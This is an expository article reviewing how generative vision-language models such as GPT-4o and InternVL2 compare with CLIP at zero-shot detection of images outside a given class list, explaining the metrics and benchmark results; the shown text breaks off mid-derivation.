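# Generative vision-language models as zero-shot detectors of unfamiliar images

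## What it means to detect an unfamiliar image from a list of names

An image classifier that picks from a fixed list of names will eventually be given a picture that none of the names fits. Computer vision researchers use the term out-of-distribution detection for recognizing such pictures instead of giving them the nearest name. For years they studied it in classifiers trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs. More recently, researchers have studied whether general-purpose models that handle both pictures and language can do it without training for the task, given only the picture and the names.

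Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, showed InternVL2-26B a photograph of a caracal, a medium-sized wild cat, along with a list of 200 class names. InternVL2-26B is a generative vision-language model, which takes an image and text and writes text in reply. The list included tabby cat, leopard, snow leopard, lion, tiger and cheetah, but not caracal. The researchers also gave the model a rejection option, "none of these classes". The model chose this option, gave a confidence of 99 out of 100, and explained that the animal was a caracal.

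Older systems often mistake caracals for one of the classes they were trained on. The photograph comes from NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that includes 100 caracals. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) assembled it in *In or Out?* to test classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the cutoff was set so that a conventional classifier accepted 95% of genuine ImageNet pictures, the classifier also accepted between 47% and 88% of the caracals, depending on which of eleven scoring rules was used.

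### Outside the list, whatever the training data held

The phrase "out-of-distribution" belongs to that older setting, where a classifier is trained on 1,000 kinds of object and a picture of any other kind lies outside its training distribution. This definition does not work for a model such as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that what counts as an outlier for CLIP does not depend on its pretraining data or its ability to generalise. InternVL2-26B plainly had some knowledge of caracals. If "unfamiliar" meant that the thing pictured was absent from the training data, the caracal and most ordinary photographs would probably not qualify. Outsiders also could not apply this criterion to a commercial model whose maker keeps the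 training data private.

So the papers draw the boundary around the list that the user supplies. A listed class is a name on that list, an in-list image is one whose correct label is a listed class, and an outlier is an image whose correct label is missing from the list. Being an outlier is then a fact about a picture and a list taken together. Add "caracal" to the 200 names and the same photograph becomes an in-list image, though nothing about the model has changed. Appearance does not enter into it either. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the benchmark from which Kim and colleagues took their 200 classes, treat a blurred dog as a dog. (The benchmark OODBench uses the term differently, for listed objects that look atypical.)

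This definition is harder to apply to real photographs, which tend to contain more than one thing. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule, under which an outlier may not show any listed class, even in the background. They inspected 400 random pictures from each of several popular test sets and found that many supposed outliers broke this rule, including 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes, and 41.6% in SSB-hard, which later experiments with generative models also use. A detector that correctly recognizes the listed object in such a picture is penalized. The 41.6% figure is based on all 1,000 ImageNet names. With a subset of 200, the share would be the same or lower, but probably not zero.

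Even in NINCO, whose makers checked every image, it can be debatable whether an image is an outlier. Kim and colleagues cite InternVL2-26B's answer of "spider web" for a NINCO photograph of a spider as an example of a mistake. But "spider web" is one of the 200 names, and the model's explanation mentions a web visible in the background. If the web is there, the picture is not an outlier under the stricter rule.

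Researchers also sort outliers by difficulty. Near outliers resemble the listed classes, as a caracal resembles a leopard, and far outliers do not. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) counted test sets as near if they differed from the listed classes only in meaning, and as far if the images also differed obviously in style. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because few things are clearly remote in meaning from all 1,000 of its varied classes. They put the hard sets (NINCO and SSB-hard) in the near group and the easier ones (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O) in the far group. As a result, the near group contains NINCO's fireworks, staplers and forest paths as well as its caracals. A model's score on near outliers is therefore best read as its score on sets that were hard for earlier detectors.

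### How a contrastive model scores an image

CLIP is a contrastive model: it turns images and texts into vectors separately and measures how well they match. To classify a picture, one wraps each listed name in a short phrase such as "this is a photo of a leopard", passes it through the text encoder, and compares the result with the vector for the picture. The comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. For image $x$ and the $i$-th of $K$ names, with $I$ the image encoder, $T$ the text encoder and $t_i$ the phrase,

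$$s_i(x)=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(t_i)}{\lVert I(x)\rVert\,\lVert T(t_i)\rVert}.$$

The name with the largest $s_i$ is the predicted label. To detect outliers one also needs a membership score, a single number that should be high for in-list images and low for outliers. The largest cosine similarity is the obvious candidate. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed passing the similarities through a softmax first, which makes them positive and forces them to sum to one, and then taking the largest. They called this maximum concept matching:

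$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. The system accepts an image if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it as an outlier.

The softmax helps because it takes account of the other names. Suppose there are 100 names and two pictures, each with a highest cosine similarity of 0.26. For the first picture the other 99 similarities are all 0.15, and for the second they are all 0.23. The highest similarity doesn't distinguish the pictures, but the softmax gives the first a score of about 0.0111 and the second about 0.0103, so a threshold of 0.011 accepts the first and rejects the second. Ming and colleagues observed the second pattern, in which all the names match about equally well, for outliers.

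How much the softmax helps depends on the list of names. With the 1,000 ImageNet names, a version of CLIP, and a threshold that accepted 95% of in-list images, the softmax reduced the share of outliers accepted from 69% to 43%, averaged over four outlier sets. With a list of car models, and plants, scenes and textures as outliers, the detector accepted less than 0.1% of outliers with or without the softmax.

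Without a threshold, a contrastive model cannot decline to answer, because some name always has the largest similarity to the image. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, describe this as a closed-set assumption, since using any finite list presupposes that the right answer is on it. They took the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and, for each one, removed the correct name from the list. Each of the six contrastive models they tested then made 50,000 false acceptances, where a false acceptance means assigning an outlier to a listed class. This follows from the set-up, but the scores only partly separated these errors from correct answers. At thresholds that kept 95% of the correct answers from the ordinary test, roughly half of the answers that passed were errors.

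One way to try to cover unfamiliar images is to list every noun in the language. Miller and colleagues tested a mild version of this, adding names related to the ImageNet classes but not too close to them, and found that both ordinary accuracy and the rejection of outliers got worse as the list grew. They had somewhat more success adding 2,500 random strings of letters as decoys for outliers to match. This cut the model ImageBind's false acceptances from 50,000 to 22,872, but also lowered its accuracy on in-list images from 76.8% to 68.4%.

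### What a generative model offers instead

A generative model receives the picture and the whole list in one prompt and generates an answer. It can compare the names with one another and with the picture, and it can follow instructions about what to do when none fits. The prompt can therefore relax the closed-set assumption by offering a rejection option. Unlike a similarity score, the model can also refuse to answer or give an out-of-list answer, which names a class that was not among the options.

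Membership can be judged from three outputs. The simplest is the chosen label: the model accepts the image if it picks a listed class and rejects it if it picks the rejection option. This gives only a yes or no, so a user who wants fewer false acceptances has no threshold to adjust. Asking the model to write a confidence figure in its answer provides one. Kim and colleagues ask for one figure per class, 201 in all with the rejection option. They normalise the figures with a softmax and use the largest one belonging to a listed class as the membership score. This score is the counterpart to the contrastive score, but it comes from numbers the model generated as text.

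The remaining output is the probability the model gives to a particular answer. A generative model writes by computing, at each step, a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Users can therefore obtain an answer's probability even if the model writes a different answer, but they need access to the token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

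Researchers call all these approaches "zero-shot", which is a weaker claim than it may seem. Ming and colleagues use the term to mean that the method uses a pretrained model and the class names, with no training on in-list images. Similarly, *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes the setting as one without further training on in-distribution data. Under either definition, the model may have seen the classes before, and it very likely has. The method may also use extra hints. *Vision Also You Need* has a generative model suggest names for possible outliers, then gives those names to a text encoder along with the listed ones. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of in-list images also requires some in-list images.

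### Measuring how well a score separates

Ten invented images, six in-list and four outliers, show how the usual measures work. The last column records whether the model labeled each in-list image correctly.

| Image | Kind | Membership score | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | in-list | 0.95 | yes |
| B | in-list | 0.90 | yes |
| C | in-list | 0.85 | no |
| D | in-list | 0.75 | yes |
| E | outlier | 0.70 | – |
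| F | in-list | 0.60 | yes |
| G | outlier | 0.60 | – |
| H | in-list | 0.40 | no |
| I | outlier | 0.30 | – |
| J | outlier | 0.10 | – |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-list image scores above a random outlier, with ties counting half. The six in-list images and four outliers here form 24 pairs. Images A, B, C and D each score above all four outliers, which gives 16. F scores above I and J and ties with G, adding 2.5, and H scores above I and J, adding 2. The total is 20.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 85.4%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. In tests of a real system, CLIP, Miller and colleagues measured 79.7% with the largest softmax value and 72.2% with the largest cosine. Their test differs slightly because it compares only correctly labelled in-list images with images whose name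 they had removed from the list.

FPR at 95% TPR (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-list images. A lower rate is better. Accepting five of the six in-list images would give only 83%, so the threshold has to be 0.40, which admits all six. Outliers E and G also pass, but I and J do not, so the FPR is 2 out of 4, or 50%.

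The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If H had scored 0.05 instead of 0.40, AUROC would drop moderately, to 77.1%. But the threshold would have to fall to 0.05, so every outlier would pass and the FPR would double to 100%. A few in-list images with very low scores, perhaps because they are mislabelled, can therefore give an otherwise good detector a high FPR.

Papers differ on which group they count as "positive", which matters when comparing their results. The definitions above count in-list images as positive, as do Ming and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues, while Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive. AUROC is the same either way, but Zhang and colleagues' convention, taken literally, turns the other measure into the share of in-list images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. For the ten images above, that share is 2 out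 of 6, or 33%.

### Calibration is a separate property

AUROC and FPR depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by 100 would leave both unchanged, even though A's score would become 0.0095, which no one would read as near-certainty. Calibration depends on the values themselves. When a well-calibrated model gives a confidence of 90%, it is right about 90% of the time.

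The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and actual accuracy, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|.$$

The ECE for the six in-list images can be calculated by treating their scores as confidence in the label. Images A, B and C have an average score of 0.90, but only two of their three labels are correct, a gap of 0.233. Images D, F and H average 0.583, also with two correct labels, a gap of 0.083. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 15.8%. Dividing all the scores by 100 would raise it to about 66%.

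Maximum concept matching is a real example of a score that separates well but is useless as a probability. On a list of 100 ImageNet classes, with photographs of plants as outliers, Ming and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.8%. The threshold in that experiment was about 0.011. Cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so with 100 names and a temperature of 1 the score cannot exceed 7%. Conversely, a scorer that gave each of the ten images in the table a 60% chance of being in-list would be perfectly calibrated on them, because six of the ten are in-list, but its AUROC would be 50%.

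The distinction dates back to the standard baseline. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used a classifier's largest softmax probability to detect both errors and outliers, and warned that this probability, on its own, is a misleading measure of confidence.

Between the two kinds of measure lies the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Imagine letting a model answer only when its confidence is high enough. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. For $N$ answers ranked from most to least confident, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula

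$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)},$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident answers. For A, B, C, D, F and H the successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, and their average is 0.186. Lower is better, but zero was never within reach. Even if both errors had come last in the ranking, the result would have been 0.089. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, AURC reflects both how often the model errs and how well its confidence ranks the errors, so a more accurate model can win with a poorer ranking. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018), subtract the best achievable value for this reason, which here leaves an excess of 0.097. AURC shares AUROC's indifference to the actual values: *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification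 Tasks* (2025) points out that any strictly increasing transformation of the confidences leaves the risk-coverage curve alone while it may change the calibration.

Whether separation or calibration matters depends on who uses the number. An engineer who can collect some in-list images and set a threshold needs separation and can ignore the scale. Someone who reads "95% confident" in a single reply has no threshold and needs calibration. Calibration on one kind of image does not carry over to another. Kim and colleagues compute ECE (reported ×100) and AURC (reported ×1,000) on in-list images only, so a model could do very well on both and still call a caracal a cheetah with a written confidence of 99.

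## Seven generative models compared with CLIP on 200 classes

The caracal answer comes from a larger evaluation that Kim and colleagues released in October 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They put the same question to seven generative models and compared the results with those of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP. The three commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The four open models were LLaVA-v1.6 with 7 billion parameters, GLM-4v with 9 billion, and InternVL2 in sizes of 26 and 76 billion. The researchers left an eighth model, Qwen-VL-Chat, out of the main results because it gave usable replies to fewer than 1% of the queries.

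### The prompt and the score

The prompt opens with the task, which is to choose among the 200 names and the rejection option and to give a confidence for each. It then tells the model to choose the rejection option if it cannot place the image in any of the 200 classes, is unsure whether the image belongs to one of them, or judges that it belongs to another class. The second condition means that the test partly measures caution. A model that cannot tell whether a blurry photograph shows a listed animal is following its instructions when it rejects the image, but the scoring counts that as a mistake.

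Kim and colleagues added the rejection option because the models often gave outliers a name that was not on the list, or no name at all, when supplied with only the 200 names.

The guidelines, which come next in the prompt, require the model to give every class a number between 0 and 100, even when it rejects the image, with at least one number above zero. Its answer must be the class with the highest number and one of the 201 options. The prompt ends with two sample answers, one for an image that fits one of the listed classes and one for an image that fits none of them. When the prompt had only one sample, the model tended to copy it regardless of the image.

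Earlier studies of written confidence had asked for one figure, for the chosen class, but the membership score here draws on all 201. If $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are the figures for the listed classes and $c_0$ is the figure for the rejection option, it is

$$S(x)=\max_{1\le i\le K}\frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{c_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is again a temperature. Only the differences between the figures matter. An image that gets 80 for "leopard" and 5 for the rejection option scores high, and one that gets 80 for "leopard" and 90 for the rejection option scores low. The figures need not add up to 100. Kim and colleagues dropped that requirement after seeing that the models answered better without it, particularly on outliers.

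### The images

The full benchmark has 94,908 images. Because of cost, time and the commercial services' rate limits, Kim and colleagues used a 25% sample of 23,031. It contains 2,200 in-list images, 13,074 near outliers (1,304 from NINCO and 11,770 from SSB-Hard) and 7,757 far outliers (2,500 from iNaturalist, 1,290 from Textures and 3,967 from OpenImage-O). Their table swaps the Textures and OpenImage-O counts, apparently by mistake. Textures has only 5,640 images, so a quarter of it cannot be 3,967, and OpenCLIP's overall results match its results on the separate sets only with the counts as given here.

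SSB-Hard therefore supplies 57% of the outliers and has the most influence on any overall figure, even though many of its pictures show an ImageNet class. In the far sets, such pictures make up 25.6% of Textures, 4.9% of OpenImage-O and 2.5% of iNaturalist, according to *NegRefine* (2025). Even with only 200 names, some of the "false acceptances" below are probably correct answers.

The in-list images have the opposite problem. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes and found that 4.3% showed none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Another 9.5% had the wrong label but showed some other ImageNet class. The 200 classes used here include many animals that Kisel and colleagues left out, so the rates may differ. But if they are similar, a perfect detector would reject about one in-list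 image in 25, and these rejections would be counted as errors. They would use up most of the one in 20 that FPR at 95% TPR allows a detector to reject.

### Near outliers separate the models

The table gives the AUROC for each set of outliers, along with accuracy on the in-list images. All figures are percentages.

| Model | In-list accuracy | NINCO | SSB-Hard | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | All outliers |
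|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.8 | 89.0 | 77.4 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 85.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.4 | 85.3 | 78.4 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 83.5 |
| GLM-4v | 69.4 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 88.3 | 72.3 | 62.4 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 74.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.1 | 72.2 | 58.1 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 73.7 |
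| InternVL2-26B | 90.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 81.3 | 85.6 | 74.2 | 61.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 2.5 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 50.1 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 50.1 |

Two of the seven generative models beat OpenCLIP overall. These scores count only replies in the required format, but GPT-4o still leads when OpenCLIP is scored on the same images.

Five systems do well on far outliers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2-76B match or beat OpenCLIP on iNaturalist and Textures, and trail it by no more than a point on OpenImage-O. Both models do much worse on near outliers. Claude's AUROC drops from 94.9% on iNaturalist to 58.1% on SSB-Hard, which is not much better than guessing, while OpenCLIP's drops from 92.5% to 78.4%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-list images, even GPT-4o accepts 22% of NINCO outliers and 39% of SSB-Hard outliers, compared with 2% of iNaturalist outliers.

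The models' ranking depends on the measure. Claude's overall AUROC is ten points below OpenCLIP's, yet at the 95% threshold it accepts fewer outliers, 49% against 61%. This can happen because Claude's written scores tend to bunch at the extremes, so one threshold works tolerably and no other works better. Scores from most of the open models bunch so badly that these models accept 100% of outliers. A user who needs one working threshold might therefore prefer Claude to OpenCLIP, despite its lower AUROC.

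### The most accurate model was among the worst detectors

InternVL2-26B classified in-list images more accurately than any other model in the table, but only LLaVA-v1.6 was worse at separating them from outliers. GLM-4v was about 20 points less accurate than InternVL2-26B, but its AUROC was 16 points higher. Kim and colleagues say that the two abilities have no clear-cut relationship, but that models that are better at recognizing images are generally also better at detecting outliers. Their results give little support for that general trend. Across the seven generative models, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall AUROC is 0.36, and it drops to roughly zero without LLaVA-v1.6, which is last on both.

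The rejection option helps explain why. Accuracy here is the share of in-list images that get the right name, so rejecting an in-list image lowers it. A model that rarely rejects images avoids this loss but assigns more outliers to listed classes. In a sample of 5% of the benchmark, InternVL2-26B assigned 73% of outliers to a listed class, compared with 44% for InternVL2-76B and 16% for GPT-4o. LLaVA-v1.6 rejected nearly everything, so its accuracy was only 2.5%. GPT-4o is impressive because it was nearly as accurate as InternVL2-26B while rejecting most outliers.

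So choosing a detector requires testing models on images that belong to none of the listed classes, because the best classifier is not necessarily the best detector.

### A stronger CLIP closes the gap

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro outperform OpenCLIP, and their figures support this. But they used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller OpenCLIP models. It divides each image into squares of 32 pixels, whereas the larger ViT-L/14 uses squares of 14 pixels and captures finer detail. They also scored ViT-B/32 using only the listed names, although a better method existed by 2024.

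That method, called NegLabel, comes from Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. It adds a large number of "negative" labels from a database of words, choosing those least similar to the listed names. An outlier then has something else to match. If $s_i$ are the image's similarities to the $K$ listed names and $n_j$ its similarities to the $M$ negative labels, the score in its basic form is the share of the softmax that goes to the listed names:

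$$S_{\text{neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{n_j/\tau}}.$$

Miller and colleagues found that adding nouns related to the listed classes worsened results. Unrelated words avoid much of that harm because an image of a listed class is unlikely to match them.

*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) tested several CLIP models on the same 200 classes and five outlier sets. It used the full benchmark and averaged AUROC over the two near sets and the three far sets. The table below compares its results with the same averages for Kim and colleagues' models.

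| System | Source | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Kim and colleagues | 86.7 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Kim and colleagues | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | Kim and colleagues | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, maximum concept matching | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 83.3 | 96.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, maximum concept matching | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 84.6 | 96.9 |
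| CLIP ViT-B/16, NegLabel | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 86.1 | 98.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, maximum concept matching | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, NegLabel | Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 88.8 | 98.1 |

GPT-4o's advantage disappears on AUROC. ViT-L/14 equals it using the listed names alone, and with negative labels is about two points ahead on near outliers. A difference of half a point means little, because GPT-4o was tested on only a quarter of the images and its figures leave out the 15% that it did not answer properly. Still, there is no evidence here that a generative model is needed to reach this AUROC.

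Even at the same size, CLIP does better in the second study, by more than five points on far outliers. The two ViT-B/32 models have different training data, which may explain some of the gap, but the scoring may explain more. Maximum concept matching usually computes confidence with a temperature of 1, which keeps it below 3.6% when there are 200 class names. Kim and colleagues cannot have used that temperature, because they report a calibration error of only 2.4% for OpenCLIP, whose accuracy is 87%. They probably used the same confidence to detect outliers, in which case their baseline had a less suitable temperature as well as a smaller model.

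CLIP results for the full list of 1,000 ImageNet names are easier to find, but comparing them with GPT-4o's 86.7% would be unfair because CLIP scores lower with the longer list. With ViT-B/16 and NegLabel, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured 86.1% on near outliers for 200 names and 73.2% for 1,000. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar 75.2% for NegLabel with 1,000 names, and 76.7% for a later method, AdaNeg. GPT-4o would look ten points better than CLIP against those results, but most of the difference comes from the length of the list.

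There are also reasons to be cautious about the CLIP figures. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, found that CLIP-based detectors tolerate noise in the image but are highly sensitive to the phrasing of the text. CLIP is also well suited to photographs like those in ImageNet, and it did worse on textures. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used a list of 23 kinds of texture, with other textures as near outliers, none of the zero-shot CLIP methods reached an AUROC of 70%. Kim and colleagues did not test their generative models on such a list, so it remains possible that a generative model would do better where CLIP is weak.

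Kim and colleagues also compared the generative models with conventional detectors, which learn from labelled in-list images. SCALE, the best they list for near outliers, reaches 84.8% on near and 94.0% on far outliers, a little below GPT-4o. But it uses a ResNet-18 classifier, a small network by current standards. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues averaged the predictions of a larger trained classifier with those of two classifiers built on CLIP ViT-L/14 and got 91.9% on near and 98.5% on far outliers. They also list CombOOD at 95.7% on near outliers, though they had trouble reproducing its results. Someone who has labelled examples of the listed classes can therefore do better than GPT-4o did.

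### Ten classes and very small pictures

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as "cat" and "truck" and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The outliers came from six other collections, and the sample had 40,568 images. GPT-4o was the only commercial model they tried.

Most scores were much higher than with 200 classes. GPT-4o reached an overall AUROC of 98.3%, InternVL2-26B 96.7%, OpenCLIP 96.0% and InternVL2-76B 94.3%. LLaVA-v1.6, which had been useless with 200 classes, reached 93.7% and named 84% of the in-list images correctly. GLM-4v fell from 77.9% to 67.8%. Qwen-VL-Chat, which produced enough usable answers this time, scored 31.0%, so far below 50% that it was usually more confident about outliers than about in-list images.

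Kim and colleagues take the results as a sign that generative models handle low resolution well. They may be right, but the shorter list and the choice of outliers also made the task easier. Photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits make up 63% of the outliers, and these are easy to tell apart from classes such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is a better test because it contains similar small photographs of different classes. GPT-4o scored 96.6% on it and OpenCLIP 91.6%, while the two InternVL2 models fell behind OpenCLIP at 87.7% and 85.9%.

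This is also where GPT-4o compares best with stronger contrastive methods. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) lists NegLabel with CLIP ViT-B/16 at 94.6% AUROC on CIFAR-10's near outliers, two points below GPT-4o's figure for CIFAR-100. The gap is much larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-list images, where NegLabel accepts 29% of near outliers and GPT-4o accepts 5% of CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o gave usable answers for only two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. But it suggests that GPT-4o may have an advantage at a strict threshold that barely shows in AUROC, and the same could be true with 200 classes.

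### Model size and the order of the names

Kim and colleagues compared three sizes of InternVL2. On the 200 classes, the overall AUROC rose from 56.9% at 4 billion parameters to 61.6% at 26 billion and 74.1% at 76 billion. They present this as a scaling law, but it rests on only three models, which also differ in more than size because each contains a language model from a different family (Phi-3, InternLM2 and LLaMA 3). With CIFAR-10, the 26-billion-parameter model did best. GLM-4v also beat the largest InternVL2 on the 200 classes, although it has only 9 billion parameters.

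The order of the names in the prompt also affected the results. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the 200 names into 14 groups, such as birds, domestic dogs and musical instruments. For each in-list image, they moved the group containing the correct name to the front or the end of the list, and in a separate trial they shuffled all the names. Compared with the original order, InternVL2-26B classified images more accurately and detected outliers better when the correct group came first, and did worse on both when that group came last or the names were shuffled. The researchers infer that the model favours names that appear early in the list. They suspect this comes from its training data, where the words for the objects in a picture mostly appear near the beginning of the text.

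A user could not obtain this improvement, because putting the right group first requires knowing the answer. It also makes the detector look better than it is. Outliers have no correct group, so their lists were always in random order. Only in-list images got this help, which alone would widen the gap between their scores and those of outliers. The shuffled trial is more informative because it treats both kinds of image alike. It shows that part of InternVL2-26B's modest performance depended on the original order of the list, which puts many related animals next to each other. A user who lists the names alphabetically could get a different result from the same model.

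### The reasons the models gave

In a separate trial, Kim and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers. GPT-4o described a bald eagle by its white head, yellow beak and large wingspan. It rejected a photograph of a centipede, a class on the list, and said the animal resembled a millipede. Its confidence was 80 for the rejection option and 40 for "centipede". It also wrongly accepted a bird from OpenImage-O as a lorikeet, with a confidence of 95, and cited the green plumage and colourful face. A person without specialist knowledge might make the same mistakes.

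The other models' explanations were cruder. InternVL2-26B described one picture as a person in a swimsuit bending over a bucket, then rejected it on the grounds that it did not clearly show any of the classes, although the correct class was "bucket". LLaVA-v1.6 rejected a junco because it was a bird and so supposedly belonged to none of the 200 classes, although 17 of them are birds by GPT-4o's grouping.

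Kim and colleagues conclude from such cases that models which interpret visual features in more detail are better at detecting outliers. The examples fit that view, but they are a handful of selected answers. Under the prompt, models also give their prediction first, then the confidence figures, and their reasoning last, so the reasoning may justify the answer without having produced it. The error in the bucket case looks more like a failure to use the list than a failure to recognize what is in the image.

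Kim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models too often accept unfamiliar images as belonging to one of the named classes. Generative models train mostly on images paired with matching text, which may bias them towards agreeing that one of the names offered applies. Alternatively, later training to follow instructions and suit human preferences may have made them less likely to go beyond what the prompt contains.

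No experiment supports either guess. A test would need models that differ only in the suspected training step, and these seven differ in almost everything. The results are also mixed. LLaVA-v1.6 also learned from matching pairs, but it rejected too much. The idea that models are reluctant to leave the list is hard to reconcile with the fact that the rejection option was added because they kept leaving it. A bias towards agreement could still partly explain InternVL2-26B's results, but it cannot account for the whole pattern.

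### What one answer costs

For InternVL2-76B, the prompt takes about 5,350 tokens of text and the image another 256. The prompt is long partly because it repeats the whole list of names six times, in the task, the guidelines and the sample answers. The reply takes about 1,936 tokens, nearly all of them for the 201 confidence figures. Kim and colleagues estimate the computation by multiplying the number of tokens by the number of parameters in the language model, here 70 billion:

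$$7\times10^{10}\times(5{,}350+256+1{,}936)\approx5.3\times10^{14}.$$

A contrastive model encodes the names once and can reuse the results, so each new image needs only one pass through the image encoder and a few hundred quick comparisons. By the same rule, ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has about 300 million parameters and processes 257 tokens, needs about $8\times10^{10}$ operations per image. That is several thousand times fewer, yet the model matched GPT-4o's AUROC and easily beat InternVL2-76B's.

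The commercial models were priced by the token. At the prices of the time, the 5% sample of 4,170 images cost $73 with GPT-4o, $193 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and $228 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 2 to 5 cents an image. This would be acceptable for a few hundred pictures that a person would otherwise have to check, but hard to justify for millions if CLIP does the job equally well. Much of the expense comes from asking for a number for every class. Asking only for a label would shorten the reply to a few tokens but would not produce a score.

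### No repetition on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this test on models released in 2025 or 2026. The ranking of the seven models therefore describes 2024 systems, and current versions of Claude or InternVL may accept fewer near outliers. The CLIP comparison is also dated, since contrastive models have improved.

The most similar later study, by Kisel and colleagues, gives models all 1,000 ImageNet class names but no rejection option, so it measures only classification. It includes the same version of GPT-4o, which the researchers kept because of continuing problems with access to GPT-5. On the original labels, with off-list answers counted as wrong, GPT-4o classified 75.4% of images correctly. Two newer open models, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 64.1% and 63.9%, and SigLIP 2, a recent contrastive model, scored 84.1%. All four improved with corrected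 labels, and SigLIP 2 (87.1%) and GPT-4o (81.3%) remained first and second.

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than OpenCLIP on 200 classes, but clearly less accurate than SigLIP 2, a stronger contrastive model, on 1,000 classes. Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well the seven models rejected outliers, so this result does not establish how SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o would compare at that task. It does suggest that a repeat of the study should include a current contrastive model and vary the number of classes.

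## Why the written scores are nearly all or nothing

GLM-4v separated in-list images from outliers fairly well in the 200-class test, with an AUROC of 77.9%. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-list images, it accepted every outlier, which is an FPR of 100%. InternVL2-76B and LLaVA-v1.6 also accepted every outlier at that threshold, on each of the five outlier sets. InternVL2-76B's results on iNaturalist look contradictory because its AUROC is excellent (95.6%) but its FPR is the worst possible (100%).

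Kim and colleagues found that the models typically wrote 100 for one class and 0 for all the others, which puts the membership score at one end of the scale or the other. InternVL2-76B produced almost no scores in between, while GPT-4o produced some. A little algebra shows why this leads to an FPR of 100% and how many outliers the models assigned to a listed class.

### Two scores allow only one real threshold

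Suppose every image gets either a high score or a low one. Let $a$ be the share of in-list images with the high score and $b$ the share of outliers with it. A random in-list image beats a random outlier if the first scores high and the second low, which has probability $a(1-b)$. The two tie if both score high or both score low, and ties count half. So

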